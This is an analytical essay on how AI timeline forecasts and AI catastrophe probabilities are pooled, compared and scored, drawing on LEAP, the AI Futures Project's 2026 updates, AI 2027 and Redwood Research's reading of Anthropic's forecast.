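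The averaged forecast is therefore too close to 50% whenever the two forecasters agree. It still has a better expected Brier score than either forecaster alone, 0.131 against 0.160. Replacing 80% with 94%, and 20% with 6%, would lower the score further to 0.118.

*Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extended the result to numerical forecasts with a short proof. A forecast's PIT value is the probability it gave to a result at or below the actual one. When distributions are averaged, the PIT value of the pooled distribution is the average of the individual PIT values. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values have a variance of 1/12, and averaging across several calibrated forecasters reduces that variance unless the forecasters' values are always equal. The pooled PIT values therefore cluster around 1/2, which means the pooled distribution is too wide.

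Gneiting and Ranjan think the same widening helps explain why averaging probabilities works so well in practice. Individual forecasts are often too narrow, and pooling them adds some of the missing width. But this correction happens only by luck, because the added width depends on how much the forecasters disagree, and they may all be overconfident about the same date.

### Pushing the pool outwards

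If an averaged probability is too cautious, the obvious remedy is to push it towards 0 or 1. Ranjan and Gneiting do this with a flexible curve fitted to past forecasts. A simpler version raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which turns a probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *a* = 2, this turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% alone, exactly as the two-clue example requires.

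Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a method that takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a fitted power. The method beat several widely used ways of pooling forecasts on 69 geopolitical events, using predictions from more than 1,300 people.

But the right power depends on how much of the forecasters' information is not shared. If both forecasters in the example had the same clue, their agreement would add nothing, and 80% would already be correct. Pushing it to 94% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.180. If the shared clue now pointed the right way only 60% of the time, the same push would worsen the score from 0.28 to 0.36.

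This is a serious worry for AI, where forecasters follow the same benchmarks, read the same papers and try the same public models. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. Squaring the odds would have cut that forecast to 0.06% and raised its log loss from 3.77 to 7.50. One question can't show that the method fails for AI, but it does show how much the method can increase log loss when a whole group favors the wrong outcome.

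For distributions over scores or dates, the equivalent remedy is to narrow each forecaster's distribution around its median before averaging. Gneiting and Ranjan report that weather forecasters who did this multiplied the widths by factors between 0.65 and 1.03, which were estimated from past forecasts. AI forecasters have few settled questions to estimate a factor from, and none about the 2040s, so any factor they choose is mostly a guess about how independent the forecasters are.

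### When forecasters disagree about how AI works

The case for each pooling method depends on why the forecasters disagree. They may share a view of how AI progresses and differ only on numbers, such as the slope of a trend they both extrapolate. Combining their forecasts then partly cancels out their errors, and the truth is likely to lie between them. Or they may hold rival theories, with one thinking that today's methods are enough to reach general AI and the other thinking that something essential is missing. If one of them is right, there is no reason to favor the date halfway between their forecasts.

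The table shows how much this matters for the 2028 and 2034 forecasters. It gives each pool's expected log score (lower is better) if the date follows the first forecaster's distribution, and if it follows a distribution of the same width centred on 2031.

| Where the truth is centred | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, so the first forecaster is right | 2.46 | 3.82 |
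| 2031, halfway between them | 2.77 | 1.82 |

When the probabilities of *n* forecasters are averaged, the pooled density is always at least 1/*n* of the density that any one of them gave, so the pool's log score can be at most ln *n* worse than the best forecaster's (0.69 for two forecasters). Averaging quantiles has no such limit, and the further apart the forecasters are, the further its score can fall below the best forecaster's.

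The evidence from other fields is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared quantile and probability averaging on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better, whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found less support for quantile averaging in 49 studies of expert judgment. Quantile averages were the most informative of the pools he compared, but a test rejected their calibration at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, when calibrated forecasts should have produced only two or three rejections. Economic forecasters work from much the same published data, so their disagreements may be mostly about numbers, whereas AI timelines look more like the case where quantile averaging is dangerous.

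Averaging quantiles also fails on the dates AI researchers give. Adamczewski reports that when AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives has no 90th percentile to average. Averaging probabilities works with both kinds of answer.

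Medians also limit the effect of extreme answers, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that median pooling is better calibrated than averaging probabilities when experts are independent and well calibrated. But when opinion splits into two camps, a few changed answers can move the median a lot. On the occupations question, Adamczewski found one large group of researchers with probabilities near zero for 2100 and another with probabilities near one. If 51 people out of 100 say 2% and the rest say 98%, the median is 2%. If two people switched from 2% to 98%, the median would jump to 98%, while the average would rise only from 49% to 51%. Adamczewski still prefers the median for this survey, though with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

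Another popular method for yes-or-no events is to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. It pools forecasts of 1% and 10% into 3.2%, while a plain average gives 5.5%. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for the plain average when a reader has no idea which of two experts to trust. That is sound if exactly one of them is right, since the reader then has an even chance of facing a 1% or a 10% risk. Averaging log odds makes more sense if each expert has separate evidence, but only if their extreme forecasts are credible. A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0% unless another forecaster says 100%.

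For long-range AI timelines, averaging probabilities is the safest default because the disagreements are largely about theory and the possible loss is limited. However, a single wide interval does not show whether forecasters fall into opposing camps. A mean of 2031 with a standard deviation of 3.35 years could describe two confident forecasters who contradict each other or a large group who are all equally unsure. Organisers should therefore publish some of the individual distributions alongside the pooled one.

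### How much of a pooled interval is disagreement

LEAP publishes enough information to separate experts' own uncertainty from the disagreement between them. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each panellist's quantiles, average the probabilities, and split the variance of the resulting distribution in the same way as the variance of 11.25 above. Across all the questions that asked for quantiles, experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. In the example of the two forecasters, disagreement accounts for 80%.

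An even split makes the pooled standard deviation √2 times a typical expert's, or about 41% larger. The forecast for work hours in 2030 fits this well. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6% of hours, a width of 27.3 points. The experts' median 25th percentile was 9% and their median 75th percentile was 28%, a width of 19 points. The two ranges give quite different impressions of how much the same experts claim to know.

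The even split also limits how fast a pooled interval can shrink. If every expert's standard deviation halved but they still disagreed as much, the pooled standard deviation would fall by 21%. If they agreed completely on the central forecast but stayed as uncertain as before, it would fall by 29%. Disagreement also matters more at longer range. For work hours, its share of the variance rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, while the pooled standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points.

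The extra width from disagreement belongs in the forecast if the experts' own intervals are too narrow. Murphy and colleagues warn that their pool is not necessarily the most accurate. If forecasters are generally as well calibrated a year ahead as they were in the AI Digest survey for 2025, an average of their probabilities will be too wide, and LEAP's short-range pools could be narrowed. Nobody knows whether forecasters are as well calibrated about 2040. If experts are as overconfident about distant dates as people usually are about unfamiliar quantities, their disagreement may be adding width that each expert should have included.

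LEAP usually asks for only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the tails of its pooled distributions, like those of the AI Impacts surveys, come mostly from the fitted curves. To score the tails, an evaluator would also need to ask panellists for their 5th and 95th percentiles.

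## How published AI timelines compare in width and revision

Forecasters who publish a date for advanced AI are rarely forecasting the same event. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, uses several milestones, including these:

- An *automated coder* is good enough that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
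- A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Expert-beating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for the automated coder. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panellists to forecast when most of the panel would agree that general AI exists. It defined general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

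Other forecasts concern "transformative AI". In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used it for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and estimated when it would arrive from the computation needed to train something like a human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050.

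| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 to Apr 2030 (80%) |
| Halstead | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2050 (80%) |
| Lifland | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Jan 2030 | Jun 2027 to Oct 2070 (80%) |
| Metaculus | 2025 | General AI | About 2030 | None quoted |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years ahead (80%) |
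| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | General AI, if before 2100 | 2047 | None quoted |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | General AI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (50%) |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every task | 2047 | None quoted |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | None quoted |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | None quoted |

The Metaculus and AI Impacts figures come from RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which quotes them without intervals. It calls the AI Impacts survey the most recent large one as of early 2026, but the answers date from 2023. The survey's forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and its date for every occupation was 48 years earlier.

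The LEAP experts' interval looks narrower than it is because it assumes that the panel agrees general AI exists before 2100. The median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the median without the assumption is about 2057, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 2042 to 2091, a width of 49 years instead of 26. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions, but a reader who sees only "2050" will think the experts expect general AI sooner than they do.

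The three AI Futures Project forecasters use the same model with different inputs to forecast when AI will automate coding. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, while their 90th percentiles are spread over 40 years. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is just over three years wide, Halstead's is 23 years and Lifland's is 43. They mostly agree that AI might automate coding very soon, but disagree about how long it could take if it doesn't.

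Testing that disagreement will take years. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027, and Lifland's percentiles imply roughly 16%, so an arrival by then would favour Kokotajlo by about 3 to 1. Kokotajlo gives only a 10% chance that none will arrive by the end of April 2030, and Lifland nearly 50%, so that outcome would favour Lifland by about 5 to 1. Both comparisons require that nobody deliberately slows AI down, for example through a government-ordered pause, because since August the group's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

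Uncertain inputs alone can make a timeline wide. In the simplest version of the August model, Kokotajlo starts from a guess that AI makes software engineers twice as fast. He expects the gain over normal speed, now 1, to double every five months. He thinks an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up in an April survey of Anthropic's employees gives September 2027. Starting from a 1.2-fold speed-up, the top of the range METR found in a study whose results it thought were biased downwards, gives May 2029.

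Cotra's report shows how much one input can matter over a longer period. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the true one.

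### One group's forecasts through 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts for the automated coder three times between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Lifland's 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None in the text |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

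In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo deliberately made their forecasts wider than the model's. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for unknown errors in the model and shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but added probability at both ends, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no general AI even in 2050. He didn't tie the 9% to a defined milestone, so it will be hard to score.

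In April, the medians moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Both forecasters now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

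By August the group had added two more methods of estimating the date, one based on AI's effect on programmers' speed and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became "slightly more confident". Their agreement was a weak reason to narrow a forecast, because he had supplied the guesses that went into all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs.

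Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the model, thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, so he cut them to 60% and 80%. This made his forecast wider than the model's, but only by moving probability to later dates.

In November the group sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gave expert-beating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These dates are not directly comparable with the August medians for the automated coder, which is an easier milestone.

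### Scoring the November surprise

The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Its log loss is at least −ln 0.04 = 3.22, and the other authors' distributions have higher losses. A forecaster who gives an event a 4% chance expects an average loss of 0.17.

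The model's intervals may have been too narrow. Or the model may have been well calibrated and an unlikely event happened, in which case the authors were right to revise their forecasts and had nothing else to correct.

If a model with suitably wider intervals would have given the speed-up a 15% chance, then the speed-up was a little under four times as likely under that model as under the original. An evaluator who started with even odds between the two would still give about a one-in-five chance that the original intervals were adequate.

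The surprise may also have been picked out afterwards, since a model that makes ten independent predictions has a 34% chance of seeing at least one result land in its top 4%. That objection is weak here because the model exists mainly to predict AI's effect on the speed of AI research. The group's history also suggests a mistake. In December it had lengthened its timelines by three to five years from its AI 2027 model, mostly because of changes to the modelling rather than new evidence. About two years of the five came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The November evidence suggests that this speed-up was larger than the revised model allowed.

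General AI progress was also faster than the model predicted. In August, the model started from a top score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed growth of 15 points a year, which implied a score of about 164 or 165 in early November. The actual top score was 174. This supports the view that the forecasts were too slow, though the same improvement in AI models probably explains both errors.

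However, the 1.7 is inferred, not measured. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase and stressed how uncertain that was. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives the speed-up of about 1.7. The table shows how much this result depends on the estimated rate of improvement and AI's share of the increase.

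| Speed relative to the earlier rate | AI-driven speed-up if AI's share is 40% | AI-driven speed-up if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 1.72 | 2.44 |

If there is only a 60% chance that the true figure reached 1.7, the expected log loss falls from 3.22 to 1.95. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, which would make AI's share smaller. He also notes that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect AI to take much longer to outperform experts often think that data from other fields will be the bottleneck, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds.

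A third reading, from Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is that forecasters had failed to update on earlier evidence. He argues that METR's findings should not have been such a shock, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting rapid internal progress for months. The August inputs give this some support, since Kokotajlo assumed that AI was doubling programmers' speed even though Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold gain. He thought the employees had probably overestimated it. Mowshowitz nevertheless puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

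The most likely explanation is that the August intervals were too narrow on the fast side, so widening them would have helped only on that side. Halstead's adjustment widened his forecast on the slow side instead, as did most of Lifland's December adjustment.

The size of the November revision is harder to defend than its direction. In one method, the group kept the August model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. Forecasters should update on evidence this way if their model is right. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations can have shown a speed-up that large, so the new date depends on the most extreme combinations of his guesses. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

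Using simpler extrapolations, they got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. They also said they had no firm explanation of why the August model was wrong.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The AI Futures Project also checks its forecasts by comparing the pace of events with the pace in AI 2027, a scenario for AI from 2025 through 2027. A pace of 100% means that progress matches the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. They later raised this to 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%.

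The method gives feedback years before the final milestone, and forecasters can convert the result directly into a revised date. In August, for example, the group calculated that a pace of 75% would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027.

Estimates of how fast AI is progressing relative to AI 2027's predictions depend on choices its authors make after seeing the data. In February, averaging across categories of prediction put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete was rising at 104% of the pace of one version of the scenario's curve and 66% of the pace of another, which the group had originally published by mistake. In August the authors dropped old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these had been a clear miss. AI 2027 predicted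 that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. Some of the apparent improvement in pace may therefore come from dropping old predictions.

Large errors can also cancel out in an average. If one quantity moves at 30% of the predicted pace and another at 170%, the average is 100%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's effect on the speed of AI research was at only 17% of the predicted level. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates use different evidence, but the overall pace in August did little to indicate the change.

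Above all, pace isn't a proper score, because it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Two forecasters who both predicted 85% for SWE-Bench Verified would get the same pace grade, even if one gave an 80% interval of 73% to 88% and the other gave 82% to 88%. Their interval scores, where lower is better, would be 15 and 81. Scoring AI 2027 properly would have required a range for each quantity when the scenario came out.

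With such ranges, readers could also have judged whether a pace of 65% counted against the authors' forecast. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the authors put about an 80% chance on events moving more slowly than the scenario.

### Confusing the most likely year with the median

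When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for general AI was 2027, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers took the scenario to mean that its authors expected general AI in 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when work on the scenario began, and the group didn't want to rewrite a nearly finished draft after it changed. Lifland, interviewed for AXRP's *50* (2026), said it was debatable whether the scenario's dates represented the median or the most likely outcome.

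A forecast's most likely year and its median differ because timeline forecasts have long tails. AI can't arrive before today, but it could take many decades. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that beats experts. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year (2027) with his January 2026 median (December 2030). This made the change in his forecast look larger than it was. The two dates are almost four years apart, but his median had moved by about two and a half years and his most likely year by one.

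Writing a scenario one step at a time makes the problem worse, because each step can be plausible while the whole scenario is too fast. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each of which most likely takes four months but takes six on average, since delays can add much more time than shortcuts save. If the writer gives each stage its most likely length, the scenario will take 20 months, while the real process takes 30 on average.

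### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

AI companies' forecasts are often vaguer about both the event and its probability. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In January of that year, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would "most likely" arrive in 2026 or 2027. In February he said that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would "possibly" come by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, an evaluator could at least score the February forecast's upper limit of 2030.

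In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. Redwood inferred that powerful AI should be able to do, without human help, almost all the work in AI research, in other scientific research that people can do remotely, and in most remote office jobs. It would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

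If AI could automate AI research but not office jobs, the forecast would be neither clearly wrong nor fully right. The public might also have to wait to judge it if companies kept their best models private.

Anthropic gave no probability, so Redwood assumed about 50% and set it against its own estimate of 6%.

| Outcome by July 2027 | Log loss for 50% | Log loss for 6% | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
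| No powerful AI | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.9 to 1 for Redwood |
| Powerful AI | 0.69 | 2.81 | 8 to 1 for Anthropic |

Redwood acknowledges that a miss would therefore be only weak evidence against Anthropic's view, and it proposed intermediate milestones to provide evidence sooner. In Redwood's path to powerful AI in March 2027, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would fully automate their work by December. Redwood built this path by compressing the AI 2027 timeline, and Anthropic never committed to it.

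Whether events have kept to that path depends on the measure. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in April was ahead of the June milestone, while Kokotajlo's August guess of a twofold speed-up was behind it. But Redwood's forecast has proved too slow in one respect. It relied partly on METR's trend, which suggested that AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and METR reported a result slightly above that in May. This weakens one argument for the 6%, though a three-hour software task is still far from a Nobel Prize winner's work.

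Amodei made one prediction with an earlier deadline, saying in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood judged that this hadn't come true, though it called the situation complicated. It also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. Some Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them only 20–40% faster, although it was probably writing most of their code.

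### Whether wide timelines can guide decisions

Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a wide timeline. Well-informed people have disagreed about AI for years, and many have expertise or evidence that others lack. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that most of these people are very unlikely to be right. Even the best-known advocates of short timelines have mostly given wide ranges. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

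The obvious complaint about such a wide range is that nobody can plan with it. One reader, who tells friends "between 2030 and 2040", told Ord that most of them already find that uselessly vague. Ord worries that ministers will hear a wide range and choose whichever date suits them. RAND objects more fundamentally that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular policy would change that chance.

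A wide timeline is more useful when converted into probabilities for particular deadlines. Suppose an official will fund a precaution if there is at least a 10% chance of an automated coder by the end of June 2027. All three August forecasts from the AI Futures Project meet that threshold, so the official would fund the precaution whether the interval is 3 years wide or 43. The width matters more for slow projects. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reproduces, the chance that AI surpassing experts arrives is 28% during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next. A project that has no effect until 2033, and is worthless if AI arrives first, therefore keeps only 37% of its expected value.

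Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Ord, agrees that timelines should be wide but thinks most people should focus on short ones. He argues that early arrival is more dangerous, that near-term plans are easier to make, and that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer. His argument is about where effort does the most good, so it doesn't give forecasters a reason to narrow their intervals.

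RAND's objection also applies to narrow forecasts. A forecaster who is certain that general AI will arrive in 2031 has not said whether a treaty or a limit on computing power would delay it. RAND recommends asking forecasters how their timelines would change under different policies. The AI Futures Project has taken a step in this direction. Its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and its August model can estimate how much limits on computing power would delay AI.

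## Scoring small probabilities of AI catastrophe

An official deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs to know when advanced AI might arrive and how much harm it might do. Forecasters usually express the risk as a single probability, such as a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

A probability is sharper the further it is from 50%, so a forecast of 1% is much sharper than one of 50% and as sharp as one of 99%. A forecaster who says 1% is claiming to know much more about what will happen than one who says 50%, although many people hear 1% as the more modest answer.

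Some people give a range instead, such as "10 to 90%". An evaluator can't score this as an interval forecast, because a yes-or-no event resolves to 0 or 1, and neither lies between 10% and 90%. The range could mean that the forecaster might move anywhere within it after more thought, or that the experts they trust disagree that much. It could also mean that the risk is 10% if AI companies are careful and 90% if they aren't.

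Whatever the range means, a coherent forecaster still has one probability, which is the average of the values in the range, weighted by how plausible they find each one. Someone who finds everything from 10% to 90% equally plausible has a probability of 50%. For small risks, the average is harder to guess from the range. If a forecaster gives a range of 0.1% to 10%, the average is 2.1% if they spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale and about 5% if they spread it evenly in percentage points. Both are higher than 1%, which can look like the centre because it is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. An evaluator should therefore ask for the average as well as the range.

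### The 2022 tournament's estimates

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

| Outcome by 2100 | Brier score for 3% | Brier score for 0.38% | Log score for 3% | Log score for 0.38% |
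|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction from AI | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.941 | 0.992 | 3.51 | 5.57 |

If AI doesn't cause extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast will score better than a 3% forecast by 0.0009 on the Brier score and 0.027 on the log score. Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower forecast require a total log score difference of ln 20, or 3.00, which would take about 112 independent non-events of this kind. The chance that none of 112 such events happens is 3.3% if each has a 3% chance, and 65% if each has a 0.38% chance.

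Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Any evaluator alive in 2101 will record "no extinction", which gives the best score to whoever said 0%. A forecaster who cares only about their score should therefore say 0% whatever they believe, even if the scoring rule is formally proper. Forecasters who expect a milestone to come late also lead until it arrives, but with extinction that lead can never reverse.

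Earlier deadlines don't help much. For extinction from AI by 2030, the median forecast was 0.02% among AI experts and 0.0001% among superforecasters. Although the experts' figure is 200 times higher, it would take about 15,000 non-events to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the superforecasters. The tournament also asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would leave survivors who could score the forecasts. The experts' median for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, so 28 non-events would be enough, but no one can observe even one before 2100.

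The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

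Estimates of small probabilities are also unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament, explains that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. As described earlier, changing the format of the answer lowered the public's median estimate of extinction by a factor of about a million. Differences in knowledge between experts and superforecasters could not plausibly change estimates that much.

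### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Smaller disasters leave survivors to assign credit and blame, but people often examine the forecasts only after a disaster has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the attention given to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. They also describe how an Italian court sentenced scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

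Scoring forecasts only when a disaster occurs rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, because false alarms aren't counted. Scoring only the benchmarks on which results jumped similarly rewards those who always predict jumps. Forecasters therefore sometimes have to choose between being honest and looking skilled, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. An expert sees a signal that partly predicts each outcome and forecasts the correct distribution given that signal. A base-rate forecaster ignores the signal. An "extremist" sees the signal but shifts every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Lower scores are better.

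| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest outcomes only (about 5%) | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Base-rate | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but ranks first when only the highest outcomes are scored. This effect disappears if the signal is strong enough for the expert to predict most extreme outcomes. AI catastrophes are the opposite case, because nobody has a reliable signal of when one will occur.

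Giving disasters extra weight, instead of ignoring everything else, causes the same problem in a milder form. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the loss by *w* whenever a disaster happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* then gets the best expected Brier or log score by reporting

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

With a weight of 100, someone who believes 1% does best by reporting 50%.

The threshold-weighted score in the last column avoids this. The ordinary CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, and this version adds them up only over the thresholds that matter:

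∫ *w*(*x*) (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where *w*(*x*) is 1 above some chosen level and 0 below it. The weight depends on the threshold *x* and never on the outcome *y*, so every forecast counts, including those for quiet years.

For AI, an evaluator could ask every year whether AI-enabled attacks will cause more than $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in damage, and add up the three Brier scores. Suppose a cautious forecaster always says 20%, 5% and 1%, and an alarmist always says 60%, 40% and 30%. In a year with less than $1 billion of damage, the cautious forecaster scores 0.04 and the alarmist 0.61. In a year with $50 billion, the cautious forecaster scores 1.54 and the alarmist 0.61. Someone who looked only at the bad year would pick the alarmist. Over nine quiet years and one bad one, the cautious forecaster wins, totaling 1.9 against the alarmist's 6.1. The alarmist would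 win only if such bad years made up more than about 38% of the record.

Threshold weighting protects honest forecasters, but it can't make up for the lack of data on rare events. In the simulation, the expert and the base-rate forecaster get almost the same weighted score. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better at detecting which of two forecasts was right about the extremes, and the ordinary log score often did as well or better.

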